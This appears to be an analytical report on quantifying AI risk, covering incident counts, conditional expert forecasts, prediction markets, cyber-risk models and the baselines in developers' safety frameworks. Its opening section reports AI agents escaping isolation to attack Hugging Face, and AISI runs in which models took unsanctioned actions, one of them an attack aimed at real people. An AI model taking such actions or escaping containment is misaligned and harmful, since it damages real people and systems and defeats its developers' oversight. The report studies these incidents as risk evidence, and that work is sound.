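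OpenAI's response can't have limited the attack. The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found only on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. In an event tree, "the developer notices and intervenes" would be marked as failed during the attack, even though OpenAI intervened later.

AISI has published a count that includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. The trigger was internet access during a task, and models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 test runs with that access (8.2%). If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 4% to 15%.

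An unsanctioned action leads to serious harm only if it also affects a real person or system, does something damaging, and continues until it is too late to stop. The first of these conditions can't always be relied on to prevent harm. The attack that Mythos 5 attempted during an AISI test in July 2026, described earlier, was aimed at real people.

Ten cases also provide little information about the later steps. Even if none of the ten had led to serious harm, the 95% upper bound on the chance that an unsanctioned action leads to serious harm would be 26%, by the same calculation as for clean test results. That bound would apply only to similar actions under the same supervision.

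### From incidents to probabilities

Counts of AI incidents depend on what companies choose to disclose. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents in a year and another has 50, but each publishes five. An outsider would think from the reports that they were equally safe, and the first would look more dangerous if it disclosed more. Nuclear plants have less choice about what to disclose because the NRC requires reports and has inspectors on site to check. Inspectors still sometimes find what the reports omit, as they did with the tenth precursor of 2024.

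Estimating a rate also requires the number of exposures. The NRC knows how many reactors were running and for how long. For the Hugging Face breach, the exposures would be the evaluations OpenAI had run with similar agents and isolation. One breach in 100,000 evaluations would suggest a rate a thousand times lower than one in 100, but both would produce the same news story. AISI's count is more useful than a list of incidents because it includes the 112 runs without unsanctioned actions.

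Even a complete count of incidents reflects the precautions in place at the time. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The rate before July will overstate the later risk if the company's new precautions work, but may understate it if newer models are better at escaping. The nuclear industry also changed its plants after Three Mile Island, but much of the equipment stayed the same, so its old failure records remained useful. An AI developer, by contrast, may replace both the model and its safeguards within months.

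No one appears to have published a precursor probability for the Hugging Face breach or any other AI incident. The calculation would need an event tree with at least four probabilities: that the isolation fails, that an escaped agent attacks something, that the attack succeeds, and that nobody stops it in time. Some of these could come from repeated tests, as the NRC's figures for generators do. But the probabilities may not be independent, because an agent capable enough to escape is probably also better at attacking and avoiding detection. If so, multiplying four separately measured rates would underestimate the risk, as it does for two generators that the same fire can disable.

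## Expert forecasts that depend on a condition

When nobody has measured the probabilities in an event tree, analysts often ask experts to estimate them. Many of the questions include a condition, such as "if AI models become as good as expert virologists". Some respondents treat the condition, C, as evidence about the rest of the world and estimate the conditional probability of harm, P(H | C). Others imagine someone bringing C about and work out the consequences, which gives the counterfactual probability. Readers can't tell from the published percentage which of the two a respondent estimated.

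### A fivefold rise

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, people who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. FRI asked them how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then asked again supposing that AI had each of thirteen hypothetical capabilities. The table shows the median expert answers from FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

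| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The test in the second row is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The safeguards in the last row include protection against jailbreaks and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together they remove about nine-tenths of the increase in the third row. Because the question combined the safeguards, the answers don't show how much each would contribute.

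The sample was small and largely self-selected. According to *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, FRI invited about 1,500 experts and 3% completed the survey, perhaps because FRI had told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. People who give that much time to a survey on engineered epidemics may worry about them more than their colleagues. This bias would probably distort the 0.3% more than the ratio between the first two rows, since a worried expert may give higher answers to both questions.

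### Why the rise may not be an effect

Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME's *In the Loop* column that AI could have made human-caused pandemics "five times more likely than they were just a year ago". The survey does not support the two assumptions behind this claim, that the 0.3% was the risk a year earlier and that AI caused the whole increase.

In a hypothetical example, an expert thinks that AI progress could be fast or slow and that the test result itself does not affect the risk.

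| AI progress | Probability | Chance that AI matches the virologists | Risk of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10% | 84% | 2.1% |
| Slow | 90% | 4% | 0.1% |

This expert's overall risk is 0.1 × 2.1% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.3%. If AI matches the virologists, the probability of fast progress rises from 10% to 70%, so the risk rises to 0.7 × 2.1% + 0.3 × 0.1% = 1.5%. The expert gives the same two answers as the median respondent, even though the test result is assumed to have no effect. Fast progress could raise the risk in other ways, for example by improving AI tools for designing viruses or by leaving governments less time to respond.

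The forecast could also understate the effect of the capability alone. If experts expected a high score to alarm governments into tightening security, the 1.5% would already include that protection.

The 0.3% isn't the risk without the capability either, because it averages over worlds with and without it:

P(H) = P(C) × P(H | C) + P(not-C) × P(H | not-C)

An expert who gave the probability of C as 10% and the two risks as 0.3% and 1.5% would have to put the risk without C at 0.17%. The ratio between having the capability and not having it would then be nine, not five. No one could consistently give these two risks and also put C above 20%, because C alone would then contribute more than 0.3%. (The medians of a group don't have to obey the formula.)

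The wording leaves unclear whether the experts gave conditional or counterfactual probabilities. FRI's memo *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the condition as "if certain evaluation results were achieved in the first quarter of 2026". This is phrased as a counterfactual, like "if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy". But people learn something from an evaluation result, so respondents may have treated it as evidence. It is also unclear from the description whether respondents should have held the general pace of AI progress fixed.

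A test score can't cause an epidemic, so a counterfactual question would have to name an action, such as releasing a model with that score. The answer might be different for training the model and keeping it private, although both actions would meet FRI's condition.

The 0.4% figure for safeguards has the same weakness. If major economies require DNA screening, governments may also be taking biological threats seriously in other ways, which would make the safeguards look more effective than they are. An attack may also have already frightened governments into acting, which would make the safeguards look less effective than they are.

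### After the condition was met

AI had met the VCT condition before the survey results came out. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the VCT, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Because FRI's condition concerned a team, FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio separately compared o3 with five teams of virologists and found that, as of April 2025, it already matched the best one. Most respondents had expected this to happen after 2030. FRI thinks AI has probably also met a second condition, which involved long written answers about biological threats.

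The experts need to put the risk at 1.5% now only if C is all they have learned, but they also know which model passed, when it passed and what else it could do. In the hypothetical example, an expert who learned that AI had matched the virologists while progress was otherwise slow would lower their estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 0.1%.

In a later FRI survey, conducted some time after August 2025, when o3 had already passed, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median was again 0.3%, even though their definition was in one way broader, since it counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage as well as those that killed 100,000 people. This is weak evidence against reading the 1.5% as the new risk, because the panels differed and some of the later forecasters may not have heard about o3's score.

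The forecasters also disagreed by far more than a factor of five. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher.

### Forecasts about a trial

Parry and colleagues could check some of their panel's judgement because they asked it to predict the results of the Active Site trial before anyone outside the project knew them. The table gives median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three central tasks.

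| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Biosecurity experts came between the other two groups. The superforecasters were closest to the actual result, although they too expected models to help much more than the models did. Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result. The success rates were low, so a group that habitually gives low numbers would have done well whether or not it understood laboratory work.

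Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimate from the 15 people who had predicted the trial best fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what the outbreak risk would be if a repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models, found a larger effect. If 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, the median forecast was 0.7% instead of 0.3%. The forecasters therefore associated a fivefold measured uplift with roughly double the risk.

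One possible reason for the smaller increase is that novices account for only part of the risk. Trained scientists and laboratory accidents could also cause an outbreak, and better help for novices would leave that part unchanged. Suppose a share s of the 0.3% comes from people whose chance of success rises in line with the trial's. Then

1 + s × (5 − 1) = 0.7 / 0.3, so s ≈ 1/3

The forecasters also gave a median of 1.3% if half the participants succeeded. The same calculation with a tenfold increase gives s ≈ 0.37, so the two answers are fairly consistent. This is only one interpretation, since the forecasters may instead have assumed that governments and developers would respond to an alarming trial.

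A randomised trial removes confounding from the estimate of uplift, but not from the estimate of how uplift affects outbreaks. The panel expected only 7% of people with models to succeed in 2026, so a result of 25% would suggest that models had also improved at tasks the trial didn't test, such as planning an attack. Those other improvements may account for some of the increase from 0.3% to 0.7%.

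Comparing two specified scenarios at least avoids the problem of an average baseline. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert put the probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. FRI rightly says only that such questions "partially identify" the added risk. For example, strict regulation might slow progress and also reduce the risk in other ways.

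### When one catastrophe prevents another

Forecasters sometimes unintentionally change the answer to a question by adding a condition to simplify it. In *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes*, Garrabrant (2018) criticises questions about when advanced AI will arrive "conditional on no other catastrophe happening first".

In the post's example, Alice thinks that without nuclear war, AI would be equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years. She thinks the same of nuclear war without AI, and treats the two dates as independent. Whichever comes first prevents the other. If she ignores war, her median date for AI is 50 years away.

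Conditioning on AI coming first gives a much earlier date. If AI arrives a fraction x of the way through the century, the chance that war has not happened by then is 1 − x, so the condition makes late dates for AI less likely. Given that AI comes first, the density of x is 2(1 − x), and the probability that AI has arrived by x is 2x − x². This probability reaches one half at the median, x = 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.29, or about 29 years. The post gives the median as 33 years, but that is the mean.

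Long waits for AI are under-represented among futures with no war before AI arrives, because each extra year is another in which a war could start first. AI therefore arrives earlier on average in these futures, even though nothing has sped it up.

A reader of the post gave an example of how odd the results can be. Suppose a landing on another planet will take 50 years if all goes well, and there is an even chance of a disaster that delays it. The average wait is 60 years if the delay is 20 years, and 80 years if the delay is 60. But if the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe, the condition excludes it and the average falls back to 50 years.

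Garrabrant proposes a different procedure. Alice imagines a future at random. If it ends in nuclear war in year 40, say, she replaces it with a random future in which neither war nor AI has occurred by year 40, and repeats this until she gets one that ends with AI. This restores her median of 50 years. Giving each future in which AI comes first a weight of 1/(1 − x) produces the same answer, because it compensates for the chance that war would have come first. The same kind of reweighting can correct for selected cases in courts and banks.

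Garrabrant's procedure can fail if AI and war have a common cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an arms race. If there is one, there is an 80% chance that a war in year 10 prevents AI, and otherwise AI arrives in year 20. If there is no arms race, there is no war and AI arrives in year 60.

| Question | Chance that AI arrives in year 20 |
|---|---|
| Given that no war comes first | 17% |
| Using Garrabrant's procedure | 17% |
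| If war were impossible | 50% |

The procedure replaces each future lost to war with one that escaped war, and five in six of the futures that escaped war have no arms race. Another reader suggests asking Alice what she would predict if her model left out other catastrophes, which gives the 50%.

### Markets with a condition

In a *prediction market*, forecasters trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so the price is an estimate of its probability. A *conditional* market refunds every trade if a stated condition isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed choosing policies by comparing the prices in such markets, a system he calls *futarchy*.

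Suppose a trader pays p for a contract on H that depends on C. The trader's expected profit is

P(C) × [P(H | C) − p]

The trader breaks even when p = P(H | C). The market therefore rewards people for estimating the conditional probability, and a trader who bids the counterfactual probability loses money whenever it is higher than the conditional one.

*Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, describes a 2022 market in which traders bet points instead of money. Traders put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Other prices implied a 5.4% chance if it didn't. The declaration itself may explain the difference, since NATO and Russian aircraft could clash. Dynomight considers this the likely explanation, but notes that a declaration would also suggest that NATO's leaders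 were aggressive, and aggressive leaders might raise the risk in other ways, such as by sending tanks.

Conditional market prices can differ even if everyone knows that the choice has no effect. Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, imagines an election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush while North Korea threatens a nuclear attack. There are seven equally likely states. In two of them, North Korea attacks regardless of who wins. Clinton wins in three states and Bush in four, and each candidate's states include one with an attack. Market prices would therefore imply a 1/3 chance of an attack if Clinton wins and a 1/4 chance if Bush wins. A voter who followed evidential decision theory might prefer Bush for that reason, while one who followed causal decision theory would see no difference.

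The common cause here is whether the North Korean leader stays in power, so separate markets for each case would remove the difference. But ten such yes-or-no factors would require 1,024 markets for each candidate, and someone would have to know which factors mattered.

### Two coins

Critics of futarchy say it can choose the wrong option even when market prices directly decide what happens. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson responds to Dynomight's two-coin example. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B either always lands heads, with probability 59%, or always lands tails. When the markets close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds trades on the other coin.

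Suppose coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and everyone knows that the organiser will reveal which a day before the market closes. If B always lands heads, the price of a contract on it will rise, the organiser will flip it, and the contract will pay $1. Otherwise the price will collapse and the contract's holders will get their money back. A contract on B is therefore worth almost $1 before the reveal, even though B is less likely than A to land heads. Bolton Bailey ran this market as an experiment, and traders did bid B far above A. The better coin still had the higher final price, because by then everyone knew which kind B was.

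In a second version, the final prices can be wrong too. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the markets close at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals coin B. Suppose that B has the higher price before the reveal. Half the time, the markets close first and the organiser flips B. The other half of the time, the reveal comes first, and the organiser flips B only if it always lands heads. The price of B should be

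P(B lands heads | organiser flips B) = 0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ 0.74

B's price of 74 cents is higher than A's 60 cents, so if the markets close before the reveal, the organiser flips B, the worse coin. That mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. If B had a 45% chance of always landing heads, its price would be 62 cents and the mistake would lower the chance of heads by 15 points.

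In an earlier post, Dynomight also claims that no payout rule can fix the problem as long as the market refunds trades whenever the price closes too low. Dynomight's argument compares two traders who both think there is a 50% chance that the market will go ahead, and an 80% chance that the coin will land heads if it does. If the market doesn't go ahead, the first puts the chance of heads at 40% and the second at zero. Their overall probabilities of heads are therefore 60% and 40%. But under any payout rule they expect the same return from the same bid, because they disagree only about what happens when trades are refunded. They will therefore bid the same amount, and no one can tell from their bids which of them thinks heads is more likely overall.

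This shows that prices needn't equal counterfactual probabilities. The market may still choose the right option, because it only has to rank the options correctly. A trader whose bid would push coin B into first place can't assume that better-informed traders have put it there, and so has a reason to stop at 59 cents. How well this protects the ranking depends on whether traders know that their bids are decisive.

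Hanson accepts that the prices are biased in both versions, but attributes the bias to new information that arrives after the price forms and before someone decides. He calls this *decision selection bias* and says he has discussed it since 1999. His *Decision Selection Bias* argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices don't reflect. He recommends announcing when the decision will be made, deciding immediately after the price forms, and letting people with inside information trade. If the right moment is uncertain, he would run a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options.

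That seems a good answer for an organisation that can decide this way. It works for the same reason that the two probabilities agree once a decision-maker knows the common cause. In the screening example from the start of the report, a market on harm given release would settle near 0.00011 if traders knew only that the developer screens its models. If the developer published the screening result for a stopped model, the price would rise to 0.01, the correct figure for that model.

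Hanson's remedy doesn't help with the no-fly zone, since NATO's leaders were never going to follow a market or trade in it. It doesn't help with FRI's questions either, because no single decision determines whether AI matches the virologists.

### Making some decisions at random

Both sides agree that random decisions remove the bias. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die before each decision. On a 20, a coin toss chooses the option and the bets count. On any other number, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker can do anything, including follow the market. Because traders profit only when a coin toss decides, they should bid P(H | do(A)).

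The drawback is that a coin toss makes one decision in 20, so about 2.5% of decisions go to the worse option. That risk may be acceptable in exchange for better forecasts in most business decisions, but not in dangerous ones. Dynomight likewise hopes that NATO won't randomise no-fly zones. In the screening example, a 2.5% chance of releasing a model that the screen stopped would add 0.025 × 0.01 = 0.00025 to the yearly risk of harm from that model, more than twice the risk from a model that passed.

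Hanson suggests a less harmful version, which is to reject at random about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. Failing to adopt a good policy usually does less harm than adopting a bad one. For AI models, this would mean withholding a few that had passed the screen. A reader objects that the bets would have to be conditional on the decision being random, which seems correct. If half of 1,000 proposals would pass, random rejection stops 25 of them, while the other 500 fail in the ordinary way, so a market conditional on "rejected" would mostly reflect the ordinary failures. Random rejection also provides no evidence about what would happen if the developer released a model that the screen had stopped.

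Refunds also weaken traders' incentive to do research. If bets count only one time in 20, a trader who spends a week on research earns, on average, a twentieth of the usual reward. An organiser can offset this by running 20 markets at once, letting traders bet the same money in all of them, and choosing one at random to count.

The incentive is even weaker for rare harms. On a $1 contract, a risk of 0.01 is worth one cent and a risk of 0.00011 is worth about a hundredth of a cent. Few people would tie up money for a year to correct a price by less than a cent, and trading fees could easily exceed that.

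Dynomight also proposes reweighting the bets, much as importance sampling weights its samples. The organiser always acts on options priced above a threshold, acts on one in ten of the others, and multiplies the bets on that tenth by ten. A trader's expected profit is then the same whether the final price is high or low. This avoids the refund problem, but the organiser still has to carry out some options that traders consider bad.

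### Asking for the right probability

An analyst can ask survey respondents to imagine that someone has randomised a decision, such as whether to release model X, even though a survey can't actually randomise it.

| Probability wanted | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Conditional | "Suppose you learn that the developer released model X on January 1, and you learn nothing else. How likely is the harm this year?" |
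| Counterfactual, with the action | "Suppose a coin toss decides that the developer releases model X on January 1. How likely is the harm this year?" |
| Counterfactual, without it | "Suppose the coin toss decides that the developer withholds model X. How likely is the harm this year?" |

The difference between the last two answers is the marginal risk. Because a coin toss decides the release, respondents know that the release is no sign of safety. They also need to know what to assume about the period afterwards. The question should allow for any reactions by attackers and governments to the release, unless the analyst wants the risk without new precautions. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, explicitly estimates risks "absent further mitigations". Righetti also defines one capability by a trial result in which AI enables an additional 10% of people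 with science degrees to make influenza virus. This result is closer to the cause of the harm than a test score is, but it could still be a sign of wider progress, as could the result that Parry and colleagues asked about.

For a condition such as the VCT result, the analyst can ask respondents directly about the suspected common cause, the pace of AI progress. Respondents would estimate the risk with and without the capability, first assuming fast progress and then slow, and say how likely each pace is. The analyst can then apply the adjustment formula to these answers. In the hypothetical example above, the expert would put the risk at 2.1% under fast progress and 0.1% under slow progress, with or without the capability, which would show that the expert didn't think the capability affected the risk.

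The scenarios need to cover every possibility. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, the panel had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress, with no option for "none of these". Someone who expects a different future has to interpret one of the descriptions loosely, so two people who estimate the risk "if progress is slow" may be imagining different futures.

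Experts should estimate separately how likely a rare trigger is and how likely harm would be if it occurred, because very different pairs of estimates can multiply to the same overall probability. If another catastrophe might come first, experts should imagine that it can't happen instead of conditioning on its absence.

Analysts can also check how respondents understood a question by asking about something the condition couldn't have affected. For example, they could ask whether a high VCT score in early 2026 would change the respondent's estimate of how much companies had spent on AI in 2025. A respondent who says yes is treating the score as evidence about other facts. That is the right way to estimate P(H | C), but if the same respondent's estimate of epidemic risk also rises, some of the rise probably reflects that evidence and not the effect of the capability.

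It is unclear whether better wording would change the answers much. One reader of Garrabrant's post doubts it would, suspecting that most people already ignore other catastrophes when told to condition on their absence. FRI could test this by giving each wording to a random half of its next panel.

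## Risk models and the choice of baseline

Experts can usually estimate one step of an attack more easily than the total risk from an AI model. A *quantitative risk model* combines many such estimates into one figure for the harm an AI model adds. That figure depends on the baseline, which is what the analyst assumes attackers would have without the AI model. Under different baselines, the same release can seem to add billions of dollars of damage or none.

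### Six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt methods from nuclear power and other high-risk industries. For a cyberattack, their method has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
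3. Estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose a measure of AI capability for each factor, usually a benchmark.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if AI could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Draw a value for each factor at random from the experts' ranges, multiply the values, and repeat many times to get a distribution of possible damage.

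Expected yearly damage is therefore

attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

The first two factors give the frequency of the trigger, and the other two describe what follows from it. P(success) is a product of the probabilities of several steps, as in an event tree, because an attacker has to complete steps such as getting into a network and taking control of it. Experts estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. If attackers have two independent ways to get in and each works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7² = 51%, so a model that includes only one of them will underestimate the risk.

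In cybersecurity, the possible attackers, targets and methods make 560 combinations, and Murray and colleagues discard most of them as rare or implausible. They acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks over new ones that AI might make possible, but consider it acceptable for estimates that cover only the next 12 months.

The fourth step uses benchmarks because they are cheap and make it possible to compare AI models, whereas uplift trials soon go out of date.

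In the fifth step, the instructions encourage experts to infer an AI's other abilities from the hardest task it can solve, so their answers are conditional probabilities. That is appropriate for predicting the damage from an ordinary AI model with that score. It would fail for a model trained specifically to do well on the benchmark, because the score would no longer imply the same other abilities.

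### Ransomware against small companies

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, criminals steal and encrypt the data of a small or medium-sized company, then demand a ransom. The estimate without AI is

10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

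Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change these four factors. Because the factors multiply, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in the total. If AI raised each factor by half, the yearly damage would be about five times as high.

Recruiting experts for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts. On ransomware, where they had both kinds of estimate, the human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than the model did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

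With the best AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' answers put yearly ransomware damage between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion (the 5th and 95th percentiles), with a most likely value of $103 million. That value isn't comparable to the $102 million baseline without AI, because the baseline multiplies one best guess for each factor, whereas the $103 million is the peak of a skewed distribution with a higher average.

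The simulated experts' estimates implied that current AI raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' belief that current AI tools would hinder attackers. But the simulated experts' ranges were also narrower than the baseline's. If a baseline allows for a few enormous losses and the estimate with AI leaves them out, the average falls even if AI helps attackers.

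Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on these numbers. The risk model assumes that attackers can get past an AI model's safeguards and that defenders don't improve in response, and both assumptions make the risk look higher. It also ignores that more criminals would probably attempt attacks if attacks succeeded more often, which makes the risk look lower.

### The attempts that AI adds

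*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure to estimate the damage from giving the public access to an AI model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and divides that total among ten kinds of attack. Most of its other inputs are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method.

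One kind of attack compromises a software supplier or online service to reach its customers. Anterola and colleagues assume that attackers make 700 such attempts a year without AI and that each success costs $500 million. AI attracts less skilled attackers, who make another 35 attempts and usually fail.

| | Attempts | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 700 | 10% | 70 |
| Added by AI | 35 | 1% | 0.35 |
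| Total | 735 | 9.6% | 70.35 |

AI increases the expected damage by $175 million, but the success rate among all attackers falls from 10% to 9.6%. An analyst who looked only at that rate might conclude that AI hinders attackers. An analyst who applied the original 10% rate to the 35 new attempts would expect 3.5 more successes and overestimate the added damage tenfold.

A full calculation needs two terms:

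added successes = new attempts × their success rate + existing attempts × the change in their success rate

Anterola and colleagues calculate the harm from attempts that AI adds, but not the harm from AI making existing attempts more likely to succeed. For ransomware against large companies, they start from 50,000 attempts, half of which succeed, with each success costing $4 million. They assume that AI adds 5,000 attempts and that 60% of these succeed, which costs $12 billion. If AI also raised the success rate of the original 50,000 attempts from 50% to 60%, that would add another $20 billion.

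The 60% comes from an AISI test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 runs. Anterola and colleagues also multiply estimates from the model of ransomware against small companies for the separate phases of an attack, and get 8.4%. They describe the sevenfold difference as an open problem.

For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a figure. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check the experts' estimates against outcomes, whereas police reports and victim surveys can correct a bad estimate of cybercrime.

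### Choosing a baseline

*Marginal risk* is the risk with the action minus the risk under a stated baseline:

P(H | do(release)) − P(H | do(no release))

The second term is incomplete until the analyst specifies what else attackers could use. The figures from Anterola and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters. The table assumes the public could use every model listed and attackers would always choose the most capable one.

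| Baseline | Yearly damage due to AI in the baseline | Damage added by releasing Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $0 | $67.9 billion |
| Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6 | $49.9 billion | $18.0 billion |
| A competitor's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | $55.9 billion | $12.0 billion |
| A model just as capable, already available | $67.9 billion | $0 |

The total damage after the release is the same in every row. In AISI's test, Opus 4.6 never completed the attack and GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 runs, which explains the difference between the two middle rows. The dollar amounts are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them.

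The baseline also determines how strong the safeguards have to be. Anterola and colleagues calculate that keeping the added damage below $1 billion a year would require safeguards that cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what unrestricted public access would give them. If GPT-5.5 were already available to everyone, the same limit would allow about 8%. If an equally capable model were already available, the developer could remove its safeguards without exceeding the limit.

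No single baseline suits every decision. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what attackers could use if the model weren't released. A government deciding whether to regulate the whole industry needs to compare the risk with that of a world without AI, because its decision affects all models. Without AI, there is no risk of an AI system escaping human control, so the marginal risk from the first such system is the whole risk.

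### What the safety frameworks use

Many AI companies publish a *safety framework*, a policy that specifies which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI, found that in October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with a framework referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

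The table combines that review with the versions that Anterola and colleagues treated as current in July 2026. The entries for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon date from the earlier review.

| Framework | Baseline | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.2 (April 2026) | AI progress without significant help from AI | Automated AI research |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | No generative AI | Cyberattacks |
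| The same | Publicly available models with weaker security | Protection against theft of the model |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Tools available in 2021 | Help for novices with biological or chemical threats |
| The same | Another developer's model | Changes to required safeguards |
| Meta (February 2025) | The world without this particular model | Catastrophic threats |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Existing tools, including open-weight models | Dangerous capabilities |
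| Amazon (February 2025) | Public research and existing tools | Weapons and cyberattacks |

A single framework can use a fixed baseline for one decision and a moving one for another. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. But if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and publish information to support its claim that they are stronger.

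Under its framework, Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended security levels if its model is no more capable than public models with weaker security. The February 2025 version went further and said that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that sentence in September 2025.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened this provision to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic could lower its own requirements, but promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate it. That provision was still in version 2.2, which Anthropic replaced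 in February 2026. Version 3.0 describes safety as "a collective action problem" because the overall risk depends on several developers.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to permit comparisons with open models when a developer decides how well to protect its model from theft. According to Williams and colleagues, it is less clear whether the code permits these comparisons for other safeguards.

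### Ten small increases

Suppose a developer may release any model that raises the risk by no more than 10% over its previous one. After ten releases that each use the full allowance, the risk is

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times its original level, even though every release met the rule. After 25 releases, it is almost 11 times the original level. The increases also grow in absolute terms. If the original yearly risk was 1 in 1,000, the first release adds 0.0001 and the tenth adds 0.00024.

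A fixed baseline would prevent this. If the limit were 10% above the *original* risk, the first release would use up the whole allowance and the developer would need stronger safeguards before the second. Williams and colleagues warn of the same gradual increase across an industry, where each company judges its own contribution to be small and no one monitors the total.

### Two equally dangerous models

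Measuring risk against a competitor's model causes a different problem, which can arise without any gradual increase. Suppose 1 in 10,000 attempts at some attack succeeds if attackers have no suitable AI model, and 3 in 10,000 succeed if they have one. Two companies, A and B, release equally capable models, and having both gives attackers no further advantage.

| Models available | Successes per 10,000 attempts |
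|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| A only | 3 |
| B only | 3 |
| Both | 3 |

If A withdraws its model, attackers use B's and the rate stays at 3. The same is true if B withdraws. Each model therefore has a marginal risk of zero, although together they triple the rate. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing its model alone would not reduce attacks, and the extra attacks will continue as long as both act on that reasoning.

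Under Meta's framework, a model is critical if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two models could each enable the same catastrophe, neither would meet that definition.

A baseline without AI has the opposite fault. It assigns two extra successes per 10,000 attempts to each model, for a total of four, when together they add only two. *Shapley values*, which Murray and colleagues use to divide an increase in risk among its causes, avoid both errors. They average each model's contribution over every order in which the companies could have released the models. Here the first model released adds two successes and the second adds none, so each model's average is one. That may be a fair way to share responsibility, but it doesn't predict the effect of withdrawing one model, which would still prevent no successes.

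### The case for comparing with competitors

Even so, zero marginal risk can be a good reason to relax a safeguard. A developer controls only its own models. If attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards may burden legitimate users and cost the developer business without preventing an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic gave versions of this argument in their frameworks.

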